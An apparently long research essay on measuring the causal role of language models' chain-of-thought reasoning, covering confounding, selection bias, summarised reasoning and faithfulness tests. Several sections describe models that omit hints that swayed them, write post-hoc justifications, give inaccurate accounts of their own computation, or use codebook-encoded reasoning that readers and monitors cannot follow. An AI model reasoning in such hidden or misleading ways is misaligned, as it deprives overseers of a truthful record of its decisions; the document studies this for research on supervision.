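*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) offers a possible reason why unfamiliar text matters. Chat models' next-token predictions had three to four times lower entropy when the models continued their own text than when they continued other text. In Llama-3.1-70B, internal states track how surprising each incoming token is, and artificially raising this signal increased the entropy of the model's predictions. The model relied on a different mechanism when it reported that someone had written the start of its answer. Most of the experiments used older chat models, not reasoning models, but they suggest that a model's own report is a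 poor test of whether inserted text has affected it.

### What does "no reasoning" mean?

To find out how much reasoning helps, researchers compare a model's ordinary accuracy with its accuracy when it does not reason. There are several ways to prevent reasoning, and consistency requires them to have the same effect. They had different effects in a comparison by Ariel and colleagues, where reasoning raised one model's score on a set of maths problems by 2.7 points compared with asking it to answer directly, but by 16.0 points compared with forcing it to.

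A request changes the prompt x but leaves the model free to write any text m. Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79 percent of these requests, and those answers usually included working. If long answers are as accurate as ordinary reasoning, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, reasoning should improve accuracy only on the remaining 21 percent. The expected gain is then 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

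The wording of the request also matters. With no instruction about showing working, a panel of 29 open models always gave long answers to school maths problems. When the prompt forbade working under any circumstances, they still gave them a third of the time. On each of three benchmarks, switching from requested to forced answers reversed which model gained more from reasoning in about one in five pairs of models.

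The choice between requesting an answer and forcing one can even reverse the apparent effect of adding examples to the prompt. Showing models five solved examples before a school maths problem lowered the accuracy of requested answers by 5.7 points but raised that of forced answers by 2.9. The examples gave only final answers, and after seeing them the models almost stopped writing out their working when asked for a direct answer.

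Forcing an answer comes closer to setting m to an empty text. But an empty text may be very unlikely for a model that nearly always reasons, and writing the start of its reply can change its behaviour in other ways. Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither method isolates the effect of reasoning. A sensible report would state which method it used and how often the "direct" answers were long. Someone deciding whether to pay for reasoning should use whichever condition matches how they would run the model without it.

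### Checking the inserted text

A researcher with access to token probabilities can calculate how likely the inserted text is after the new prompt. The probability of a whole page is always tiny, so the researcher needs to compare it with the probabilities of pages the model writes itself after that prompt.

Averaging log-probability over tokens can hide a very unlikely token. Suppose a text has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.2, and we change one digit to a value that the model would choose once in a million times. That token has a log-probability of −13.8, but the average falls only to about −0.25. We therefore need to check the edited tokens individually, as well as the first few tokens after them, where the model may respond to the edit by writing "Wait".

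For a transplant, the same calculation shows which texts are plausible under both prompts. If an indirect effect appears only among texts that are very unlikely without the hint, it may reflect the model's reaction to strange text. That explanation is much weaker if the effect is about as large among texts the model could easily have written without the hint. This check covers only part of the full effect, because it leaves out texts the model would write only after seeing the hint.

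The sentences chosen using token probabilities showed that high probability alone is not enough, so it is also worth resampling the replacement from the model. If 1,000 samples contain no suitable sentence, we can be 95 percent confident that the model writes one there less than about 0.3 percent of the time. Inserting one could still show how the model would respond to it, but such a rare sentence can hardly explain the model's ordinary answers.

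## Where do confounding and selection come back?

If the mediator is the full reasoning text, an experimenter who controls the software knows everything that can affect both the text and the answer. Researchers lose this advantage when they replace the text with a single feature, such as its length, or try to separate the effects of individual steps. They can also lose it by keeping only some of the runs, or by using a summary when the provider hides the reasoning.

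### One feature of a text

Suppose we want to know whether mentioning a hint changes a model's answer. In an invented example, a model writes 100 reasoning texts with the hint in the prompt. In 40 of them it checks the options carefully, and in 60 it is hasty. It then gives the hinted answer after 20 percent of careful texts and 90 percent of hasty ones, whether or not the text mentions the hint. But careful texts mention it more often:

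| | Careful texts | Hasty texts | Hinted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Does not mention it | 10 | 48 | 78% |

Mentioning the hint seems to reduce hinted answers by 38 percentage points, but it has no effect. The care that went into the rest of the text affects both whether it mentions the hint and which answer it gives. Randomising the prompt would not remove this confounding, because all 100 texts follow the same prompt. Training the model to mention hints without making it more careful would leave its answers unchanged.

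Social scientists have the same problem when they study how people respond to texts. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a survey in which 1,886 voters rated biographies of political candidates. Biographies that mention military service may also differ in education, family and length, so a simple comparison does not isolate the effect of military service. Asking a language model to write biographies with and without it doesn't solve the problem, because the model may change related details too. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, also find that naive estimates of a textual feature's effect are significantly biased. They try to correct this by removing the part of the text's other content that overlaps with the feature.

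In Imai and Nakamura's remedy, an open language model writes each biography, or repeats an existing one word for word, and the researchers record the model's internal states. A second network learns to condense these states into a short list of numbers that represents the other features that matter to voters. The researchers can then adjust for those numbers as they would for age or income.

This method assumes separability, which means that someone could change the feature of interest without changing the others. The assumption is plausible for a line about military service, but it fails for the length of a reasoning text, which is the combined length of its steps and can't change unless at least one step changes. The method also needs internal states, which only open models provide.

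### Length, difficulty and accuracy

Researchers often study length because it is easy to measure. Harder questions make models write more and err more often, so difficulty confounds the relation between length and accuracy. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, finds that the number of tokens rises roughly exponentially with difficulty.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows both relations. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each of 90 competition maths problems and divided the problems into thirds by how often the model solved them. For R1-32B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the average reasoning lengths in tokens were:

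| Problems | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 5,300 | 4,900 | 13,700 |
| Middle third | 13,300 | 10,900 | 17,300 |
| Hardest third | 15,700 | 14,400 | 15,800 |

These averages imply that the model was right about 95 percent of the time on the easiest third, 60 percent on the middle third and at most 15 percent on the hardest. Long reasoning would therefore be associated with wrong answers even if length had no effect on accuracy. Difficulty may not explain the whole association, because correct answers were also shorter within each third. But each third still contains easier and harder problems, so difficulty could contribute to that difference too.

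The obvious remedy is to compare answers to the same question. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had ten reasoning models answer 300 maths questions and 198 science questions 16 times each. They subtracted the average length for each question from the length of each text, and did the same for correctness. Shorter texts were still more accurate for most models, especially on harder maths questions.

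Comparing answers to the same question removes every difference between questions, but not confounding by what happens during a run. *Re²* (2026), which sampled 128 answers per problem, finds that unusually long answers typically result from a critical early mistake, such as choosing the wrong approach. The mistake makes the text longer and the answer more likely to be wrong, so cutting the text short afterwards would not necessarily help.

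The relation between reasoning length and accuracy is also not always linear. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length matters mainly on questions a model solves some of the time. On these questions, accuracy is highest when the reasoning is about as long as the average correct text, or slightly shorter, and falls when it is longer or shorter than that. *ThinknCheck* (2026), which studies a small model that checks factual claims, also finds that accuracy is highest at middling lengths. It cautions that length is not the cause, because longer reasoning goes with harder claims.

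However, raising the limit on reasoning in an experiment can improve results. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of AI agents that had to deal with a bomb that changed as they worked, running 216 episodes with Qwen-3.8-Flash under each of three settings. Teams succeeded in 20.4 percent of episodes with reasoning off, 30.6 percent with up to 4,096 tokens, and 59.7 percent with no limit. This is compatible with the finding that shorter texts are more accurate, because a limit controls how much a model may write, while the length it chooses partly reflects how well the run is going.

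However, changing a token limit does not isolate the effect of length. Allowing 4,096 tokens reduced timeouts from 75 to 41, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109, so the extra reasoning helped teams to act without making their actions more accurate. A model could also use another 1,000 tokens to check its work, try a second approach or repeat itself. These uses could affect the answer differently, which would violate the consistency assumption. Reporting the effect of a particular limit or instruction is therefore better than reporting the effect of "length".

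Feng and colleagues tried to establish causation in another way. They had a language model mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts, and calculated these steps' share of all the steps in the text. From 64 answers to each question, they then chose the one with the smallest share. This raised accuracy by about 5 to 13 points on 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, and they regard this as causal evidence. But choosing among existing answers by any feature that predicts correctness raises accuracy, whether or not that feature causes correctness. In the same way, choosing patients with low thermometer readings gives a healthier group, even though the readings don't cause their health.

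A relation between groups can also disappear within them, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same questions in eight languages and replaced one word of each reasoning text with its antonym. On knowledge questions, this changed the probability of the original answer in 4 percent of cases in English and 35 percent in Yoruba, a language with far less text to learn from. The researchers suggest that models have less knowledge in such languages, are therefore less confident, and so rely more on their reasoning.

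To test this, they added confidence to a regression predicting reliance on the reasoning from the amount of text available in each language. The effect of the amount of text shrank, which they interpret as partial mediation by confidence. If low confidence caused the reliance, we would expect the same pattern within a single language, but there less confident answers relied on the reasoning no more than others did. Confidence may be a proxy for something else that differs between languages.

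### Separate steps as separate mediators

Researchers often want to know which step of the reasoning carries a hint's influence. An early step can confound the relationship between a later step and the answer by affecting both. If the prompt also affects the early step, the result is the recanting witness problem.

A simple model shows how this can go wrong. For step 1, it writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, with or without a hint. For step 2, it copies step 1. It answers 1 if the two steps agree and 0 otherwise, so it always answers 1. The hint has no effect on the steps or the answer.

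Now suppose we try to isolate the hint's effect through step 2. We keep step 1 from a run without the hint and take step 2 from a run with it. The average answer depends on how the random numbers in the two runs are related:

| Random numbers for step 1 in the two runs | How often the steps agree | Average answer | Apparent effect through step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | Always | 1 | 0 |
| Drawn separately | Half the time | 0.5 | −0.5 |
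| Opposed, so that one run writes 0 when the other writes 1 | Never | 0 | −1 |

The model's output probabilities are the same in every row. When the mediator is the whole text, how we link the noise in two runs affects claims about single runs but not the averages. Here it changes the average, because the mixture contains two versions of step 1, one in the text and one that step 2 copied. We cannot find out which row is right by running the model more often. We could choose to reuse the random numbers, but that choice would determine the result.

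We can fix this by keeping only one version of step 1. We take it from a run without the hint, place it after the prompt with the hint, and have the model write a new step 2. We then place both steps after whichever prompt we want the model to see when it answers. Step 2 now copies the version of step 1 that is in the text, so the average answer is 1 and the effect is correctly zero. Macar and colleagues followed this order when they transplanted the opening sentences of a text and let the model write the rest.

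With this method we can switch the hint on for step 1, then step 2, then the answer, and the three changes add up to the total effect. However, the size of each change can depend on the order, because the effects may interact. The number of possible prompt combinations, counting the answer, grows from eight with two steps to more than two quadrillion with 50. The method also can't isolate the part of step 1's effect on the answer that bypasses step 2, because that would again require two versions of step 1.

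### How AttriCoT scores the steps

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid mixing runs by studying one text at a time. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt into units x₁, x₂ and so on, and the model's output into units y₁, y₂ and so on, such as sentences. For each output unit yₜ, it uses a linear equation:

log P(yₜ | all earlier units) = Σₛ αₛₜ · I(xₛ) + Σᵣ βᵣₜ · I(yᵣ) + γₜ + uₜ

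The second sum covers only output units before yₜ. I is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if the software has deleted it. The constant γₜ is the value with nothing before yₜ, and uₜ is the error. The method works as follows:

1. Delete one unit and leave the rest of the text as it was.
2. Have the model compute the log-probability of every later unit, averaged over its tokens.
3. Repeat this for each unit, and fit the coefficients α and β by regression.

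A text with 50 units needs only about 50 such computations, and the model doesn't have to write any new text. βᵣₜ resembles a controlled direct effect, because it compares yₜ with and without yᵣ while every other unit stays fixed. Wei and colleagues tested the method on four open reasoning models and five sets of questions. On school maths problems, it did 15 to 30 percent better than an earlier method that masks sentences, on a measure of how well the scores match the model's behaviour when units change. This is useful evidence that the scores predict the effects of edits to the text, but not that the model relied on those units in the same way when it wrote the text.

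The linear equation can underestimate the effect of repeated information. Suppose two sentences state that a sum is 546. The final answer has a log-probability of −0.1 if either sentence is present and −3 if both are missing. Deleting one at a time changes nothing, so both get a score of zero, even though deleting both makes the answer much less likely. The addition experiments with GPT-OSS-20B showed that this can happen, since changing one copy of a number had little effect when another copy remained.

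Wei and colleagues also tried a version that deletes pairs of units. It samples as many pairs as there are units, so for 50 units it tests 50 of the 1,225 possible pairs. Any particular pair of repeated sentences then has only about a 4 percent chance of being tested.

Multiplying coefficients along a chain of steps, as Baron and Kenny's method does, doesn't give a valid indirect effect here because the coefficients measure different things. One measures how step 1 changes the probability of step 2, and the next measures the effect of deleting step 2. Deleting step 1 but keeping step 2 also misses whatever step 1 contributed by leading the model to write step 2.

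### Keeping only the correct answers

Some researchers analyse only runs where the model answered correctly, because it seems odd to ask how reasoning led to a wrong answer. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, calculate how much this selection can change a result.

They used arithmetic problems in which later calculations depend on earlier ones. Each model solved the original problem and, separately, a version in which one intermediate value had a new number. C is 1 if the model solved the original, and A is 1 if it gave the right answer to the edited version. The researchers treat A as a measure of faithfulness, because a model that really works through the steps should respond correctly to the new number. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave these results on 1,000 problems:

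| | Edited version right (A = 1) | Edited version wrong (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Original right (C = 1) | 299 | 216 |
| Original wrong (C = 0) | 208 | 277 |

Over all problems, the score is (299 + 208)/1,000 = 50.7 percent. If we keep only problems that the model originally solved, it is 299/515 = 58.1 percent, or 7.4 points higher. The gap follows from the definition of covariance:

E[A | C = 1] − E[A] = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C)/P(C = 1)

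Here the covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.0379, and dividing it by 0.515 gives 0.074. The formula requires no assumptions about how the model works. Selecting correct answers makes no difference if A and C are uncorrelated, or if the model gets everything right.

Difficulty is one reason for the correlation. On problems with one editable operation, GLM-5.3 solved 75 percent of the originals and 92 percent of the edited versions. With seven, it solved 42 and 32 percent. Keeping only correct answers therefore leaves a larger share of easy problems. Differences in the number of editable operations account for 42.8 percent of the gap, or 3.1 points. The other 4.2 points arise among problems with the same number of these operations and remain unexplained.

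The number of operations is only a rough measure of difficulty, so the 42.8 percent is not the share that difficulty causes. On problems with 11 operations, the model solved fewer originals than on problems with seven (30 percent), but more edited versions (55 percent). The share was 26.6 percent with a different measure, how far the edit moved the correct answer.

The gap was also positive in the three other models that made mistakes, at 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, but only the 6.0-point gap was statistically significant, and barely so. Counting missing answers as wrong made the gaps larger.

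A more serious concern is that A records whether the model could solve a second, closely related problem, because the researchers edited the problem and not the model's own reasoning. We expect a model that solves one problem to be better at the other, however it uses its reasoning. The experiment clearly shows that selection changes the score, but it is much weaker evidence about faithfulness.

Analyzing only correct answers could also introduce selection bias, because correctness is a collider. Suppose a model can reach the right answer either by reasoning or by a shortcut. Any correct answer it reached without reasoning must have come from the shortcut, so the two are related among correct answers even if they are independent overall. In a simulation by Pan and Pan, this bias reverses the ranking of two models. The first scores 45 percent and the second 70 percent over all answers, but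 they score 50 and 31 percent over correct answers alone. Pan and Pan's detector found no use of shortcuts in the main runs, so the bias remains a theoretical possibility there.

Pan and Pan recommend scoring every run. This is easy for arithmetic, where a program can compute the right answer to any edited problem, but much harder for questions in ordinary language. Adjusting the selected runs for difficulty was a poor substitute, removing only 23 to 34 percent of GLM-5.3's gap.

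### Keeping only the runs where something happened

Hint experiments often select on the answer in another way. When Zaman and Srivastava measure how often reasoning mentions a hint, they count only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Macar and colleagues chose texts that had led to the hinted answer.

In the invented hint example from earlier, 80 percent of texts written with the hint favour the hinted option. Of every 100 runs, 76 end in the hinted answer, and 72 of those have texts that favour it. If we keep only those 76 runs, the share of favourable texts rises to 95 percent. Placing those 76 texts after the prompt without the hint gives the hinted answer 29 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for all texts. The pure indirect effect then appears to be 15 points instead of 12. Picking the clearest example by hand could exaggerate the effect further.

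Selecting questions can exaggerate the total effect too. Suppose a hint really adds 5 points on a question where the model gives the hinted answer about half the time. With 100 runs per prompt, the question has about a 24 percent chance of passing Macar and colleagues' 10-point test. When it passes, the measured effect averages about 14 points. Rerunning the selected questions with new random seeds would correct this, but the result would still describe only questions on which hints work.

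Selecting cases this way makes sense for learning how a hint can influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning, but not for estimating the full indirect effect.

Selecting only reasoning that ended in a wrong answer has similar risks. Feng and colleagues took such reasoning, deleted an abandoned attempt and had the model continue from there. With DeepSeek-R1, deleting the first abandoned attempt raised the share of correct continuations from 20.9 to 29.4 percent, and deleting the last raised it from 9.7 to 23.8 percent. They conclude that failed attempts harm later reasoning.

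Deleting abandoned attempts from runs that ended in a wrong answer would raise the success rate even if such attempts did no harm on average. Suppose a model succeeds 40 percent of the time without an abandoned attempt. Half of all attempts lower this to 20 percent, and the other half, perhaps by ruling out a bad idea, raise it to 60 percent. Of the runs that end in a wrong answer, two thirds contain a harmful attempt. The average success rate from these texts is ⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 60 = 33 percent, and deleting the attempts brings it back to 40, a gain of 7 points. Feng and colleagues measured larger gains, of 8 to 14 points, so the gains may well be partly real. Repeating the experiment on a random sample of texts, right and wrong, would show how much of the gain is real.

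Selection can also happen unintentionally. In the study by Resck and colleagues, 97 percent of the models' outputs in English were valid, compared with 35 percent in Yoruba. The Yoruba results therefore cover only outputs with usable reasoning and an answer, which may come from easier questions.

### When faithfulness scores measure accuracy

Accuracy can also distort comparisons between models when researchers keep all the answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasovic (2024) examined a common measure of faithfulness, based on how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning. After they corrected the measure for models' preferences for certain options, such as always choosing A, accuracy accounted for 74 percent of its variance.

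If a question is easy for a model, it gives the right answer with or without reasoning, so its reasoning seems to make no difference. A weaker model that needs to work out the same answer will seem to depend more on its reasoning. This difference may show only that the question was easier for the stronger model.

One remedy is to compare models on questions they answer with equal accuracy. But a model may be accurate because it uses its reasoning well, and adjusting for accuracy would then remove part of the difference we want to measure. Adjusting for any other variable that the reasoning affects can cause the same problem.

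### Hidden and summarised reasoning

All these methods assume that researchers can read the reasoning. In September 2025, Feng and colleagues could still analyse the reasoning of a leading commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking* page, Claude 4 models return a summary instead of the full text. Claude 5 and later models leave out the reasoning by default, and users who ask for it get a summary.

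OpenAI has also withheld models' reasoning from users. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) leaves o3 and o4-mini out of its analysis of reasoning length because their actual reasoning is not public.

A summary is an imperfect measurement of the mediator, and small errors can matter a great deal. In the hint example, suppose a summary tells us whether the reasoning favoured the hinted option, but is wrong in a random 10 or 20 percent of cases. If we apply the mediation formula to ordinary runs and use the summary as the mediator, we get:

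| Errors in the summary | Natural direct effect | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 42 points |
| 10% | 40 points | 22 points |
| 20% | 51 points | 11 points |

The total effect stays at 62 points, but as the summary gets worse, more of the influence that passed through the reasoning seems to have bypassed it. The errors could also be systematic. For example, if a summary always left out references to the hint, a user could not tell whether the reasoning had mentioned it, and could wrongly conclude that the model had concealed the hint.

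Having the full text does not guarantee good measurement either. Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to judge whether reasoning mentioned a hint. The judge agreed with their own labels 80 percent of the time, but only 36 percent of the texts it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31 percent of the texts that did mention it.

If these figures describe the same sample, about 16 percent of the texts mentioned the hint, and a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the researchers 84 percent of the time. The judge flagged about 14 percent of texts, which is close to the actual rate, but most of the texts it flagged did not mention the hint. It is therefore adequate for estimating how often models mention hints in a sample like this, but not for sorting texts into groups for comparison. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other faithfulness tests using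 only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions did not change.

Researchers can correct their estimates if they know how often a summary or a judge is wrong. To measure that error rate, they need a sample of full texts with reliable labels, which users of a closed model do not have. The rate may differ between prompts with and without the hint, so researchers would have to measure it for both.

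Users of closed models also have less control over the mediator. Anthropic does not let users of Claude Fable 5.2 switch reasoning off or set a token budget for it, so they can't compare its answers with and without reasoning in the usual way. They can choose one of five effort levels, but the model determines when and how much to reason. For Claude 4 models, Anthropic charged for the full reasoning, not just the summary, so a user could estimate the length of the hidden text from the bill. The mediator would then be length, with the confounding that comes with it.

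Open models avoid these restrictions, because researchers can read and replace every token. But an open model may use its reasoning differently from the closed models most people rely on. To study those closed models, the company must either run the experiments itself or give outside researchers access to the full text of the reasoning.

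## Does a large indirect effect mean that the reasoning explains the answer?

Suppose researchers have the full reasoning text of an open model and find that a hint has a large indirect effect. They then know that the text carries the hint's influence to the answer. But a person who reads the text to understand or supervise the model also needs to know whether a reader could tell that the hint mattered. Either can be true without the other. In all four cells of this table, a professor's hint leads a model to answer B:

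| | A reader can tell that the hint mattered | A reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The text carries the influence | The model writes that the professor is probably right, and answers B because of that sentence | The hint leads the model to write a different argument for B, and it answers B because of that argument |
| The text does not carry it | The model settles on B while processing the hint, then correctly writes that it is following the professor | The model settles on B while processing the hint, then writes a different argument for B |

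An account can be accurate without having played any part in the decision, as in the bottom-left cell. People, for example, often decide at once and give their true reason afterwards.

### Persuasive reasoning for a settled answer

A large indirect effect does not even rule out the bottom-right cell. In this invented example, a model always follows the hint to the same extent when it can see it, whatever its reasoning contains:

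| Rate of hinted answers | Text written without the hint | Text written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint in the prompt | A = 10% | C = 60% |
| Hint in the prompt | B = 90% | D = 90% |

The pure indirect effect (C − A) is 50 points, because the argument shifts the model's answers even when the hint is absent. The total indirect effect (D − B) is zero, so replacing the reasoning in ordinary runs with the hint would change nothing.

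Zaman and Srivastava take their indirect effects as evidence that the reasoning is not purely post hoc, that is, not written just to justify an answer the model already had. But they measured the pure indirect effect, which can be large even when the reasoning is entirely post hoc. The total indirect effect would be a better test.

### Three ways that reasoning could mislead

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues described three ways a model's reasoning could fail to reflect how it reached its answer. They tested each on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

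| Possibility | Test | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning: the conclusion comes first | Cut the text short, or insert a mistake and let the model continue | Large differences between tasks |
| Extra computation: more tokens help, whatever the words are | Replace the text with rows of dots | No gain in accuracy |
| Encoded content: the phrasing holds information that people cannot see | Have another model reword the text | Almost no loss of accuracy |

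The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems. It changed answers on a set of logic questions more often than on any other task except algebra, but raised accuracy there by only one point.

Lanham and colleagues caution that reasoning may be unfaithful even if it is not post hoc, and that post-hoc reasoning may be faithful. Their tests change the reasoning text while holding the prompt fixed, so they measure the mediator's effect on the answer rather than an indirect effect.

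**Post-hoc reasoning.** Later work confirms that the extent of post-hoc reasoning depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict a model's final answer from its internal states partway through the reasoning. They also had another language model read the text so far and name the answer if the text had committed to one. They compared how quickly the two kinds of prediction improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between these rates was 0.417 on MMLU, where many questions need only recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. The gap differed much less between the two datasets for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

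Part of the gap may arise because people and models often give their reasons before their conclusion. But stopping the reasoning once the network was confident cut token use on MMLU by up to 80 percent with similar accuracy, so the remaining text rarely improved the answers there.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) finds that simple probes can often predict the answer before the model has written any reasoning. Pushing the model's internal states towards another answer made it give that answer, sometimes with invented facts or conclusions that did not follow. This shows that an early state can shape both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning may still have contributed to the answer, because the push came before it and may have changed the answer by changing the reasoning.

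**Extra computation.** The 2023 result no longer holds for many models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cautioned that larger models might benefit from filler tokens, even though Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had not. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reported that filler such as "1 2 3" raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on maths problems from 45 to 51 percent when it had to answer immediately. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 25 counting tokens raised Kimi K2.5's accuracy on systems of equations from 28.7 to 45.8 percent. Filler placed before the question did not help the models in that study, presumably because they had not yet processed the question.

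Filler can affect a model's answers for reasons other than hidden computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. In one multiplication test, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or fruits cut it to almost zero because the model stopped giving short answers.

If the text is the mediator, a hint cannot have an indirect effect through a fixed row of dots, because the dots are the same with and without the hint. Any effect the hint has through the model's states at those dots counts as direct. But if the treatment is the instruction to write dots, its whole effect on accuracy is indirect, through the dots, even though they don't show how the model solved the problem.

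In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to show each of the three faults. For encoded reasoning, they replaced numbers and key terms in the training texts according to a fixed codebook. The resulting model needs its reasoning, but an ordinary reader cannot follow it, which makes it a clear example of text that influences an answer without explaining it.

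Their updated tests remove the reasoning, replace it with equally long reasoning about another task, or reword it. The first gives a "necessity" score, where p is the probability of the model's answer with its reasoning and p′ the probability without it:

Necessity = (log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

The scores distinguished the three trained faults, but their size is hard to interpret. A fall from 99 to 90 percent scores 0.83, while a fall from 50 to 25 percent scores only 0.33. Comparing scores with those of a healthy model, as the researchers do, is therefore safer than reading them as the share of an answer that depends on reasoning.

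*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points out that the rewording test assumes rewording removes any encoded content, which may not be true.

### The dispute over omitted hints

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that reasoning text is not enough to explain a model's answer unless researchers also test its causal role. The paper first appeared in 2025. It sets four requirements for a faithful explanation:

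- **Causal relevance:** changing a step, for example by negating it, would change the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer rests on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor.
- **Completeness:** the text discloses every critical cause.
- **Soundness:** the steps meet the standards of good reasoning.

Soundness fits poorly with the other three. Barez and colleagues call all four necessary but also concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning.

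An indirect effect can help show whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer and whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the reasoning is complete. The paper similarly calls reasoning "causal" if its steps measurably affect the answer, and faithful only if it also includes all the important pathways. For example, researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 found that it partly used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. But when they asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

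In the same study, GPT-4o classified excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain of thought. In 21.7 percent of the papers, the method or a safety argument relied on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The share was 40 percent among medical papers, though there were only 35. These figures show how much researchers rely on the assumption, but not how often it misleads them.

Zaman and Srivastava's title is a direct reply. They object to the usual test, which counts reasoning as unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the text does not mention it. A short text cannot describe everything that happens in a large network, so the omission may only mean that the account is incomplete. To support this, they took reasoning that failed the usual test, replaced it with "..." and checked whether the answer changed while the hint stayed in the prompt. Some of their results were:

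| Model and questions | Hint | Switched to the hinted answer | Did not mention the hint | Of these, changed with "..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, ARC-Easy | Professor | 1,427 | 1,181 (83%) | 531 (45%) |
| Gemma 3 4B, ARC-Easy | Metadata | 2,282 | 2,272 (99.6%) | 427 (19%) |
| Qwen3-32B, OpenbookQA | Professor | 84 | 55 (65%) | 31 (56%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, OpenbookQA | Metadata | 488 | 471 (97%) | 1 (0.2%) |

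Zaman and Srivastava call the reasoning in the last column faithful by this second measure. The measure shows that the answer depended on the text, but a reader of those 531 Gemma texts would still not have learned about the professor. The last row supports the other side, since removing the reasoning almost never mattered when the answer was visible in the prompt.

They also used a test that trains a model to forget one reasoning step at a time. They counted the whole text as faithful if forgetting at least one step changed the answer the model gives without reasoning. For every task and hint, at least half of the texts they could test from Llama 3.2 3B passed. This standard is generous, because a text with more steps has more chances to pass.

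The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since Barez and colleagues do not ask a model to describe every computation, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all reasoning is faithful. They disagree about whether reasoning can be faithful if it leaves out a factor that changed the answer. Under the completeness requirement it can't, because such a factor is critical by definition. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. For supervision, that seems right about omissions, because a supervisor who needs to know about the professor is no better off if we call the text incomplete instead of unfaithful.

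### Does the hint appear if we sample more texts?

If a text omits the hint only because it is a brief summary, other samples might mention it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore generated 128 answers per question and kept the n answers that switched to the hinted option. If c of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen texts does so is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

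Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They averaged this over questions. With the professor hint, Gemma reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, the curves hardly rose.

The researchers see the steady rise as a sign of incompleteness, and argue that if mentions were just occasional luck, the curves would grow similarly for every hint. But faithful@k can never fall as k grows, and different starting rates alone can produce very different curves. In the table above, Gemma mentioned the professor in 17 percent of cases and the metadata in 0.4 percent. If each sample independently had those chances of a mention, faithful@16 would be 1 − 0.83¹⁶, or about 95 percent, for the professor and about 7 percent for the metadata. The difference between the curves therefore doesn't show whether the hint shaped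 the reasoning in the runs that left it out.

The automated judge makes the high figure even less certain. Besides missing most real mentions, it wrongly flagged 11 percent of the texts that did not mention the hint. If these errors were independent, the judge would flag at least one text in 85 percent of sets of 16, even if none of the texts mentioned the hint. The flat curves show that the judge does not err this often for every model and hint, but the curve for Gemma needs checking by hand. In a comparison, 80 percent of the flags from a judge based on GPT-4o were correct, against 36 percent of this judge's.

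### Hints as nudges

*Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* (Paul B, Macar and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why models leave hints out of their reasoning. Sentences in the reasoning generally serve a purpose, and mentioning a hint may bring no benefit. The hint can still nudge the reasoning along the way, so the paper argues that such reasoning is often not purely post hoc. The gradual curves in *Thought Branches* fit this account.

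It would also explain why a careful reader might notice nothing. Suppose a hint raises the chance that a sentence favours option B from 10 to 15 percent. A text of 30 independent sentences would then contain 4.5 such sentences on average instead of 3. The number varies by nearly 2 between texts, so a reader can tell very little from a single text. With 100 texts written with the hint and 100 without it, the difference would be about six standard errors and easy to detect. But only someone who already suspected the hint would make that comparison.

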